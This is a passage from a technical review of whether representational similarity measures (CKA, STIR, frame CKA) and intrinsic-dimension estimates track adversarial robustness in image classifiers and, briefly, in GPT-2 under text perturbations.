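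Their evidence came from ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde and colleagues retested the claim with CKA, Procrustes distance, nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity and RTD. They used seven convolutional architectures on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, four on a 100-class subset and seven on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training limited perturbations to a Euclidean size ε, set at several levels from 0.25 to 3 (0.25 to 1 on CIFAR-10), and standard training counted as ε = 0. At each level, they compared the representations of every pair of models at the layer before the output.

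On clean images from the full ImageNet, similarity rose with ε under all four measures. On the 100-class subset and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity had a significant rank correlation with ε. Similarity was generally high on the 100-class subset but not on CIFAR-10. The dataset therefore mattered more than the measure, and a threshold calibrated on ImageNet would not apply to CIFAR-10.

The retest groups models by the ε used in training, which is an imperfect measure of robustness. At ε = 1 on the full ImageNet, six of the architectures had adversarial accuracies between 55.7% and 67.4%, but DenseNet-161 had only 13.3%. A few failed training runs like this could obscure a real trend. The retest also compares only models trained at the same ε, so it doesn't show how similar a robust model is to an ordinary one.

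Klabunde and colleagues then checked whether robust models make the same predictions. On clean images, the models agreed less often as ε increased, even on ImageNet, where their representations became more alike. This could be partly because robust models make more mistakes and so have more ways to disagree. ResNet-18's clean accuracy on ImageNet, for example, fell from 69.8% with standard training to 53.1% at ε = 3. But agreement stayed well below the maximum that the models' differences in accuracy allowed.

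To find the source of the disagreement, Klabunde and colleagues compared pairs of the most robust ImageNet models, measuring similarity separately for images where the two models agreed and images where they disagreed. If different representations caused the different answers, similarity should have been lower for the images where they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes distance and RTD all showed slightly higher similarity for those images. Jaccard similarity was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

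That left the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. The researchers replaced it in each robust model with a new linear layer, trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training images). With the new layers, the robust models agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary models did, except in some pairs that included ResNet-18. The new layers also lowered the models' clean accuracy and robustness.

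### The layers after the comparison

A representation score ignores everything after the chosen layer, so it can miss large differences in robustness. Suppose that the models A(x) = x₁ and B(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ from the previous section have the same hidden layer with two units, x₁ and 10x₂. A's final layer outputs only the first unit, and B's adds the two together. The hidden activations are identical for every input, so the CKA at that layer is exactly 1 on both clean and attacked inputs. But at (1, 0), a change of about 0.1 can flip B's answer, while flipping A's takes a change of 1.

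Two trained networks can have identical representations at some layers and still differ in robustness. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, inserted an extra layer into a robust ResNet-18 that could only apply a linear map and add constants. They trained only this layer, for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At almost every position they tried, clean accuracy rose above the original network's, but robust accuracy could fall significantly. The layers before the insertion had not changed, so any similarity score comparing them with the same layers in the original network would have been perfect.

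Balogh and Jelasity also used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a similar trained layer in between. The combined network's robustness depended partly on where the two were joined. It lost all its robustness when more than the first few layers came from an ordinary network. When the early layers came from a robust network and the join was close to the output, the combined network stayed robust, even though its last layers came from an ordinary one. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the classes have already formed clusters by that stage, which makes the last layers easy to exchange.

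Comparing models at a late layer is therefore safer, because fewer layers remain that could add or remove robustness. The models' predictions are also worth comparing, and doing so takes no extra data. In the ImageNet retest, comparing predictions revealed the disagreement that did not show up in any of the four representation scores.

### Clean and attacked versions of the same images

CKA can also compare a network's activations on clean images with its activations on the same images after an attack. The network is the same in both cases, so a low score can only come from its response to the attack.

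For a layer with a single unit, suppose that the responses have no correlation with the clean activations. Then

CKA = 1 / (1 + q²),

where q is the standard deviation of the responses divided by that of the clean activations. A response a tenth as large as the clean spread gives 0.99, and one of equal size gives 0.5. Two models with the same sensitivity can therefore get different scores if one of them spreads its clean activations more widely.

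Cianfarani and colleagues measured this score across the layers of their two CIFAR-10 networks. In the ordinary network, clean and attacked images had similar representations in the early layers, but CKA fell almost to zero by the last layer. In the hardened network, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten of about 80 measured layers. In the ordinary networks trained on the ImageNet subsets, attacks had almost no effect on up to a third of the layers. Small input changes thus had most of their effect deeper in the network, which matters when choosing a layer to measure.

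*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same contrast for networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to different versions of one image. In adversarially trained networks, the representations of clean and attacked images were much alike whether or not training used labels.

However, this comparison adds little as a test of robustness, because it requires attacked images, and anyone who has those can count the model's errors on them. CKA would also stay high under a weak attack, as robust accuracy would. The scores are useful for showing where in the network the damage appears.

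CKA can be 1 even when an attack succeeds. If an attacker lowers x₁ by 1 for every input, each of model A's outputs falls by 1. Centring removes this shift, so CKA between the original and attacked outputs is exactly 1. But A's answer flips for every input with x₁ between 0 and 1, which is 34% of inputs if x₁ has a standard normal distribution.

The distance that each representation moves would reveal such a shift. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this distance in 48 small networks for recognising handwritten digits. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and divided each distance by the typical distance between clean images. They report that movement and accuracy can rank defences in opposite orders. The networks trained against what they call the L∞ attack lost the least accuracy under their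 own training attack, but at medium and higher strengths their representations moved the most across all the attacks.

The conflict comes largely from unequal attacks. One of the three, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by ε. The L∞ attack in this study scales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches ε, which makes it much weaker. At the same nominal ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the L∞ attack. Under FGSM at the highest strength, movement and accuracy rank the networks in the same order:

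| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM (points) | Normalised movement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Against the L∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

L∞ training reduced movement by more than a quarter but the accuracy loss by only a sixth. All the attacks took a single step, so stronger attacks might change the numbers considerably.

### Altered text in language models

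Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with text in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They altered 300 passages in six ways and ran the clean and altered versions through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At each layer, they calculated CKA between the activations for the two versions, after removing the five dimensions with the largest variance so they would not dominate the score. They also tracked intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations locally.

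Two measures of the model's output serve for comparison. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that has to be edited to turn one version into the other. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the actual next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. On clean text the loss was 3.92. These are the results when the alterations affected 30% of the text:

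| Alteration | Output divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

CKA was lowest for random characters and typos, which also changed the generated text the most. Random tokens increased the loss more and raised the estimated intrinsic dimension the most, while random characters and typos lowered that dimension in the early layers. Which kind of alteration looks worst therefore depends on the measure, and there is no single internal ranking to compare with a single measure of the model's robustness.

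Some of the low CKA scores may come from misaligned tokens rather than from the model's response. A typo can split a word into more tokens, which moves every later token to a different row of the activation matrix. Chan and colleagues cut both versions of each text to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices the same size but does not realign the words. Only two of the alterations, random tokens and shuffling, kept the number of tokens the same. For the other four, CKA reflects both the model's response and this misalignment.

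A better-controlled test compared adversarial token replacements with random ones. The attack, HotFlip, picks positions at random, uses the gradient to list 50 replacement tokens likely to raise the loss, then tries them and keeps the one that raises it most. For every accepted replacement, the control put a random token in the same position. When 30% of tokens could be replaced, GPT-2's loss was 11.03 under attack and 8.52 in the control. The attack also produced lower CKA and a larger rise in intrinsic dimension than the control did. Because the edits were in the same positions, the differences in loss and in both internal measures came from the choice of tokens.

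Comparisons between models were less clear. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of tokens at random, intrinsic dimension changed more in four GPT-2 models than in two Qwen2.5 models, but the GPT-2 models' average loss rose by 0.86 less than the Qwen2.5 models' did. Differences in tokenisation make losses hard to compare across families, but the result does not support the idea that a larger internal change means a less robust model.

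### Images that one model cannot tell apart

Two models can look alike on clean images when the different features they detect appear together. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so the two networks respond to the same images and CKA is high. They would respond differently to an image with a cat's tail but no ears.

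A method called image inversion makes such images automatically:

1. Choose a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from another class, such as a toucan.
2. Record the first model's representation of the target.
3. Change the seed's pixels by gradient descent until the model's representation of it nearly matches the recorded one.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and show the resulting images to the second model.

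When the first model is the tail detector, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. Descent adds no ears because they would not bring the representation closer to the target's.

Models A and B illustrate how inversion relates to robustness. The target is (1, 0), for which both models output 1, and the seed is (−1, 0), for which both output −1. Inverting A moves the seed to (1, 0), because A responds only to x₁. Inverting B moves the seed along B's gradient, (1, 10), and stops at about (−0.98, 0.198). The input has moved by only 0.2, but B now outputs 1, as it does for the target. For this input, A outputs −0.98, close to its output for the seed.

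Real networks behave in much the same way. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that, in an ordinary network, a small change to an image could bring its representation close to another image's. In robust networks, the matched image came to resemble the target. In examples from Klabunde and colleagues, the inverted images of ordinary networks look almost identical to the starting image, while those of robust networks acquire the fins and texture of the target fish. If an image can take on another's representation with hardly any visible change, the network must respond strongly to some small input change.

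Nanda and colleagues turn inversion into a score called STIR, for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. They take a set of original images X and invert a reference model m₁, starting from random pixels, to get a matching set X′. Then they pass both sets through the target model m₂ and calculate

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)),

averaged over several repetitions. The reference model responds almost identically to X and X′. A high score means that the target model does too, so it also ignores the changes that the reference model ignores.

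Unlike CKA, STIR depends on the order of the models. For A and B, suppose each seed is an independent draw from the data instead of random pixels. With A as the reference, X′ differs from X only in x₂, which varies little, and STIR(B | A) is 0.98. With B as the reference, the inverted inputs stay close to their seeds, so A's outputs for them are almost unrelated to its outputs for X, and STIR(A | B) is about 0.0001. The ordinary CKA is 0.99 in either order.

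In the ResNet-18 comparison, STIR separated pairs that ordinary CKA had rated almost equally:

| Pair | CKA on clean images | STIR in each direction | Worst-case STIR in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary models | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Two hardened models | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each, hardened model as reference | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 |
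| One of each, ordinary model as reference | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 |

The ordinary models represented the clean images similarly, but they differed in which changes to those images did not affect their representations. Nanda and colleagues argue that no score based on a fixed set of activations could show this difference.

Other comparisons of inverted images gave similar results. Jones reports a mean CKA of 0.67 between nine ImageNet architectures on ordinary images and much lower values on inverted ones. In the retest by Klabunde and colleagues, similarity on inverted images rose with ε on all three datasets, including the two where most scores showed no significant trend on clean images. Predictions on inverted images also became more alike. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) used stitching and found that robust pairs were consistently more alike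 than any other combination. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for the input features that models use than for how they arrange clean images.

STIR gives different scores depending on which model is the reference, and this difference might also indicate which of two models is more robust. In all three pairings of the ordinary, one-step and ten-step models, the score was higher when the more robust model was the reference. For the one-step and ten-step models, the two scores were 0.93 and 0.86. But that difference of 0.07 is not much larger than the 0.04 difference for two ordinary models that differed only in their starting weights. It would be sensible to measure how much the difference varies between models trained in the same way before relying on it.

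STIR also has no threat model. Inversion can change an image by any amount, while robust accuracy depends on changes within a fixed distance. The lack of a limit probably helps explain why the worst-case scores were so low. For those scores, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the reference model represents almost identically to the originals but the target model represents as differently as possible. The search succeeded against every pair, and even a pair of hardened models scored below 0.1.

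Equal robustness does not guarantee a high STIR score either. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and got similar clean and robust accuracies from all three. Yet STIR scores between the models were generally around 0.5, with plain adversarial training and TRADES the most similar pair. Two identical copies of a fragile model would score close to 1, because they are insensitive to the same input changes. A STIR score can be evidence of robustness only if the reference model is already known to be robust.

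### CKA around a single image

*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2022) compares how two models respond to a chosen list of small changes to one image, whereas inversion can take an image far from its starting point. The list, which the paper calls a frame, has 19 entries, including slight changes in brightness, hue and sharpness, small rotations, and crops of a single pixel.

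The response to each of the 19 alterations of an image is an estimate of how fast a layer's representation changes as the alteration begins. If an alteration moves the pixels in direction v, it moves the representation in direction Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the representation with respect to the pixels. Each model's 19 responses form the rows of a matrix, and the frame CKA at that image is the CKA between two models' matrices.

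Models A and B show the effect again when the frame consists of a unit step in x₁, a unit step in x₂, and both steps together. A's responses are 1, 0 and 1, and B's are 1, 10 and 11. After centring, the squared correlation between the two lists is 0.18, compared with 0.99 for the models' outputs on the data. The correlation is lower on the frame because the frame gives both coordinates equal weight, while the data hardly vary in x₂.

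Kvinge and colleagues applied frame CKA to ResNet-50 models trained for robustness on ImageNet with different values of ε. The model trained at ε = 3 was more similar to the ε = 5 model than the ε = 0.1 model was. They interpret this as further evidence that robust models become alike. But every comparison included the ε = 5 model, so the result could also mean that models with similar training respond similarly.

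Frame CKA is closer to a measure of sensitivity than any score based on clean images alone, because its rows are products of the Jacobian. But it ignores the strength of the response. If two models respond identically except that one's representation moves ten times as far under every change in the frame, the factor cancels and the score is 1. Centring also removes any response that all the changes share.

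The same problem affects stable rank, another statistic that Kvinge and colleagues use. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of the response matrix divided by the largest squared singular value, and it measures how many directions have substantial responses relative to the largest. For frames of random noise, stable rank generally rose with stronger adversarial training, and they describe this rise as better preservation of noise. The rise does not necessarily mean that noise moves the representation further. It shows only that the responses became more even, because stable rank stays the same if every response shrinks by a factor of ten.

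The small number of rows also increases CKA's upward bias. With 19 rows and the 2,048 units of ResNet-50's last hidden layer, random activations would score about 0.99. The bias should be smaller for real responses, but a high frame CKA in a wide layer is meaningful only in comparison with scores for unrelated models.

The frame also covers very few of the possible changes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and 19 alterations span at most 19 directions in that space. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that a frame misses changes at right angles to all its entries. For A and B, a frame with several changes, all to x₁, would give a score of exactly 1, even though an attacker who follows B's gradient would change almost only x₂.

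## Intrinsic dimension, and which set of points to measure it on

A dimension estimate describes a single set of points, so unlike a similarity score, it needs no reference model. The difficulty is choosing the set, which can be a layer's representations of clean inputs, the neighbours of one input, or all the inputs that a network confidently puts in one class. Dimension relates to robustness differently in each case.

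### Two ways to count dimensions

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (2NN) uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses such a small neighbourhood so that uneven density and curvature distort the estimate less.

The estimator works because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is then (1/t)ᵈ, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵈ. The two distances therefore become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Half the ratios exceed 2 on a line, 1.41 in a plane, and only 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

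To get a dimension from N ratios, sort them from smallest to largest, so that about i/N of them are no larger than the i-th. The relation then becomes −log(1 − i/N) ≈ d log μᵢ, which is a straight line through the origin with slope d. The least-squares slope is

d = Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ = log μᵢ and bᵢ = −log(1 − i/N).

Here is the calculation for five points:

| i | Ratio μ | a = log μ | b = −log(1 − i/5) |
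|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.788 | 1.609 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.099 | infinite, so left out |

The products ab add up to 1.85 and the squares a² to 0.92, so the estimated dimension is 2.0.

The participation ratio (PR) uses the eigenvalues λ of the cloud's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal components:

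PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

A direction with little variance adds little to the dimension. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/18 = 2, while three equal eigenvalues give 3.

The two measures can disagree. Points spread around a circle have a 2NN dimension of 1, because each small stretch of the circle is almost a line, but their PR is 2. In the earlier two-coordinate example, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ only 0.01, so the PR is 1.0002. With 10,000 points, most nearest neighbours are a few thousandths apart. At that scale the cloud looks like a plane, and 2NN gives a value near 2. With a handful of points, the neighbours are much farther apart than 0.01, and the cloud looks like a line. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) similarly warns that multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor can reduce the measured dimension to one, even though the dimension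 of the underlying surface is unchanged.

### Why high estimates are lower bounds

Halving the distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many points, which is twice as many on a line but about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, no feasible sample is dense enough. The nearest neighbours are then almost as far away as all the other points, the edges of the cloud distort the distance ratios, and the 2NN estimate is too low.

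Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes to look for a range where it stops changing. Salvatore and colleagues did this for very high-dimensional sets and found no such range. Their 2NN estimates were still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at a million points. They therefore report the values as lower bounds, and argue that the ranking of models is reliable because it was the same at every sample size.

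The PR is also too low when there are few samples, but it converges sooner as samples are added. For N samples of noise with equal variance in D directions, the PR is about DN/(D + N). If D is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the PR is about 754 for a thousand samples and about 3,063 for a million.

### Clean data in a hidden layer

Researchers most often run clean test images through a network and estimate the dimension of one layer's representations. The result describes how many independent ways the layer distinguishes those images. According to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the dimension rises in the early layers and then falls, a profile they call a hunchback. They also found that the dimension in the last hidden layer is at least ten times smaller than the number of units, and that networks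 with a lower dimension there tend to have higher test accuracy. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) found the same profile in two large image models, DINOv2 and CLIP.

These findings concern accuracy on clean data. Intrinsic dimension does not determine sensitivity, because a smooth, invertible change to a representation can make it far more sensitive without changing its dimension. Suppose one layer outputs (x₁, x₂) and another outputs (x₁, 10x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and x₁ has 100 times the standard deviation of x₂. The second layer responds ten times as strongly to x₂, but with enough points 2NN gives about 2 for both layers, and the PR rises only from 1.0002 to 1.02. If a layer multiplies its whole output by ten, its sensitivity rises tenfold and neither measure changes.

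Layer dimension can still correlate with robustness when the same intervention affects both. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that raised or lowered class selectivity, the degree to which each unit responds to one class more than to others. They measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a nonlinear estimator gave similar results.

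Networks with low selectivity had higher-dimensional early layers than networks with high selectivity. They were easier to attack, so their worst-case robustness was lower, but their average-case robustness to noise, blur and other common corruptions was higher. In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%.

However, dimension may not have caused the difference, because the more selective networks also had smaller Jacobians from input to output, which is a more direct reason to resist attack. The attacks were also weaker than AutoAttack. One was a single gradient step, and the other was PGD with steps of 0.0001, which would need more than 600 steps to reach its limit of 16/255.

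Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, use a layer's intrinsic dimension to decide where in a network to apply adversarial training. They divide each layer's 2NN dimension by its width. If this ratio is low, the data occupy few of the available directions, so a perturbation of the layer is likely to push a representation away from any that the data produce. They argue that training on such perturbations improves robustness the most.

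In BERT and a similar language model, RoBERTa, the ratio was lowest in the last layer. Perturbing only that layer avoids sending gradients back through the whole network, and training took 25–33% of the usual GPU time. Altinisik and colleagues report robustness gains of 8.6% to 28.8% for BERT on three text datasets. In the vision models they tested, the ratio was lowest in the first layer, so for them the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training. These results support using dimension to choose a layer within one model, but they don't show that a model with lower dimension is more robust than another model.

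### The neighbourhood of a single input

Dimension can also be estimated around one input at a time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used this to look for signs of an attack. Their estimate of local intrinsic dimension (LID) takes the distances r₁ to rₖ from an input to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ/rₖ)].

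Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimension (LID) of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The estimate is higher when the distances are all close to the largest one, because in high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its surface.

Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have a higher LID. Natural images of a class lie near a low-dimensional surface, but an attack can change every pixel, so it usually moves the image off that surface. The image's nearest neighbours then come from several classes and surround it in more directions.

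To test this, they calculated each image's LID at every layer, using its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the representations of about 100 normal images. They then trained a simple classifier on these LIDs to separate attacked images from normal and randomly noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was between 82% and 99.8%, depending on the attack. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random unattacked one, so guessing gives 50%.) LID beat two earlier detection measures on all five attacks and all three datasets. An attack modified to keep the LID low failed against the detector at least 95.7% of the time.

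Later work weakened this result considerably. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, retested the detector on CIFAR-10. It caught 89% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack when the attack stopped just past the decision boundary. It caught only 43% when the attack continued until the network was more confident in the wrong class, even though they had trained the detector on that attack at that confidence. The detector also missed more than half the images from a related attack that favours changing few pixels, even at low confidence. When trained on a mixture of confidence levels, it caught less than 45% of every kind of attack.

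The modified attack's failure also turned out to be weak evidence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that the attack failed because gradient descent did not lower the LID, so harmful images with a low LID could still exist.

*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020) does connect LID to vulnerability in theory, for a search system that ranks items by their distance from a query. The higher the LID around the query, the smaller the relative change that alters the ranking. But the result depends on distances between data points, and a trained network's decision boundaries need not follow those distances. Comparing two networks by the LID of attacked images also requires attacking both first, as does comparing them by CKA between clean and attacked images.

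The decision boundary describes the space around an input better. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions, and random mixtures of the directions usually reached the boundary at a similar distance. An image is therefore surrounded by a region of changes that alter its label, rather than a few isolated ones.

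Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. In the adversarially trained network, the changes became visible by about the 20th direction, while in the ordinary network they were still hard to see at the 50th. The training method affected these distances more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Unlike LID, this measurement depends on how the network responds to altered inputs. It is also close to an attack, so its distances are only upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary.

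### All the inputs that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues extend the question from the neighbourhood of an image to the whole input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" includes most clear photographs of cats and any other pattern of pixels that the network confidently labels a cat.

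They can't list such a set, so they sample it:

1. Start from an image of pure noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the pixels along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
3. Stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9, and record the image.

They collected up to a million samples and estimated the dimension of that set. For comparison, they also estimated the dimension of the set of natural images in each CIFAR-10 class.

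| Set of images | Participation ratio | 2NN dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Perceptual manifolds of a non-robust network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifolds of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The non-robust network is the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 from the pair at the start of the report's first comparison. Its perceptual manifolds extend in nearly all of the 3,072 available directions. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave a similar result at full resolution, with a PR above 135,000 out of 150,528 whether the text described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

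Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the dimension clearly fell as robust accuracy rose. The relation is looser within a single network. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, PRs ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In another with 71.07% robust accuracy, the lowest PRs were between 80 and 140, and some of the sampled deer, dogs and horses looked like real animals. Samples from the high-dimensional manifolds looked like noise.

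The trend also held on ImageNet among models with at least 70% clean accuracy, so differences in clean accuracy are less likely to explain it.

Salvatore and colleagues explain the trend by distance. If a class's manifold fills most of the input space, every image is close to it, including images of other classes. Their toy model replaces the manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

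(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second is what remains in the other directions if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509, almost as far as another random point (512). For a full-dimensional one, the formula gives about 11, although the paper's text puts it at about 50.

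In the real networks, the squared distance from the starting noise to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly smaller and closely related to those from noise.

Because this measure tests the network on inputs away from the data, it can detect differences that clean representations don't show. The sampler starts from inputs that vary in every direction and then follows the gradient. In the two-coordinate example, raising the output by 1 requires moving the input by 1 in model A but only 0.1 in model B.

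The threshold of 0.9 makes comparisons between networks less fair than they look. Ordinary networks often give their correct CIFAR-10 answers a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones give 60–70%, so a robust network must be unusually confident to reach 0.9. Confidence can also change without robustness changing. With two classes, for example, halving a network's scores means that the sampler must reach a gap of 4.4 between the original scores instead of 2.2. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold according to its own confidence on test images.

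### Whether low dimension produces robustness

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the high dimension of perceptual manifolds is the fundamental reason adversarial examples exist, and that networks can't become robust until the dimension falls. The results from the 18 networks fit that claim, but they fit equally well with the idea that becoming robust lowers the dimension. None of the networks' designers had tried to lower the dimension. Most had trained the networks to withstand attacks, and lower dimension accompanied the resulting robustness.

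The sampling method gives a reason to suspect that high sensitivity may produce the high measured dimension, rather than the reverse. A million images of pure noise would have a PR of about 3,063, and the non-robust network's manifolds have about 3,060. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the recorded images are still nearly all noise and have about the same dimension. In a robust network, the climb is long and adds large, structured changes, which concentrate the variance in fewer directions. This explanation would also account for the relation between dimension and distance, since both come from the same climbs.

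Starting the sampler from something other than noise would help to separate the two explanations. If the fragile network's manifolds fill the space, the dimension estimate should stay high whatever the starting point, provided the sampler runs long enough that its samples no longer depend on where it started. Salvatore and colleagues did start some climbs from natural images, but used them to compare distances rather than to estimate dimension.

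Treating the dimension as a fixed property of the set is also a problem. When a network's confidence varies smoothly, an image with a probability above 0.9 stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. So, strictly, the manifold has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. Networks differ in how far the manifold extends in each direction, which also affects the toy formula. If the radii of the full-dimensional ellipsoid were all 10, its squared distance would be about 160 instead of 11.

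A high dimension alone does not prove that a network is fragile. Consider a classifier that separates bright images from dark ones, where average brightness is near 0.7 in one class and 0.3 in the other. If its boundary is at 0.5, it resists every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, because such a change shifts the average by at most about 0.03. Yet its confident set extends in nearly every direction, because any sufficiently bright pattern counts as bright, including noise. People would also call all those images bright, so the example is consistent with the narrower idea that a network's concept should have about the same dimension as the human one.

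Other theories start from the dimension of the data instead of the network. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimate that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, have an intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32, depending on the estimator. Training does little to constrain the network in directions where the data doesn't vary. The weights for those directions act almost like constants on clean data, but an attacker can exploit them. For a two-layer network trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues prove that a weaker attack can succeed when the gap between the number of input values and the intrinsic dimension is wider. Under a per-pixel limit, the required attack strength goes to zero as the gap grows.

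*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rises. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks. Neither result can be used to rank two CIFAR-10 networks, because both networks use the same images with the same number of pixels. But the account by Haldar and colleagues suggests that perceptual manifolds might be so large because a network that has learned nothing about thousands of directions may stay confident as inputs move along them.

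The most direct way to test whether dimension affects robustness is to change the dimension and measure robustness. Researchers have done this mainly with hidden layers, and the results conflict. Leavitt and Morcos cite several earlier studies in which pushing weights and representations towards low rank improved resistance to attack. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) reports that adversarial training on handwritten digits worked better after ten epochs of standard training. It attributes this to the first phase finding a low-dimensional representation, which makes the second phase easier. This evidence is weaker because the comparison changed the training schedule rather than the dimension itself, and the two-phase networks trained for 20 epochs while the others trained for 11.

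*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. When a layer has fewer dimensions than classes to represent, the directions for different classes have to overlap. For example, four classes in two dimensions might point east, north, west and south. Evidence for east then lowers the score for west, so it affects the choice between north and west even though it should be irrelevant. An attacker can use this to change the answer through seemingly irrelevant inputs.

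In an artificial task where the right answer could be calculated after any change to the input, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when a layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. When classes were added without enlarging the layer, robust accuracy fell steadily. In image classifiers, the correlation between attacks and the pattern of overlap was 0.16 when a CIFAR-10 network had ten dimensions for its ten classes, and 0.89 when it had two. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It cut the number of components needed for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These results show that attacks exploit the overlap in real classifiers, though the correlation does not measure robust accuracy.

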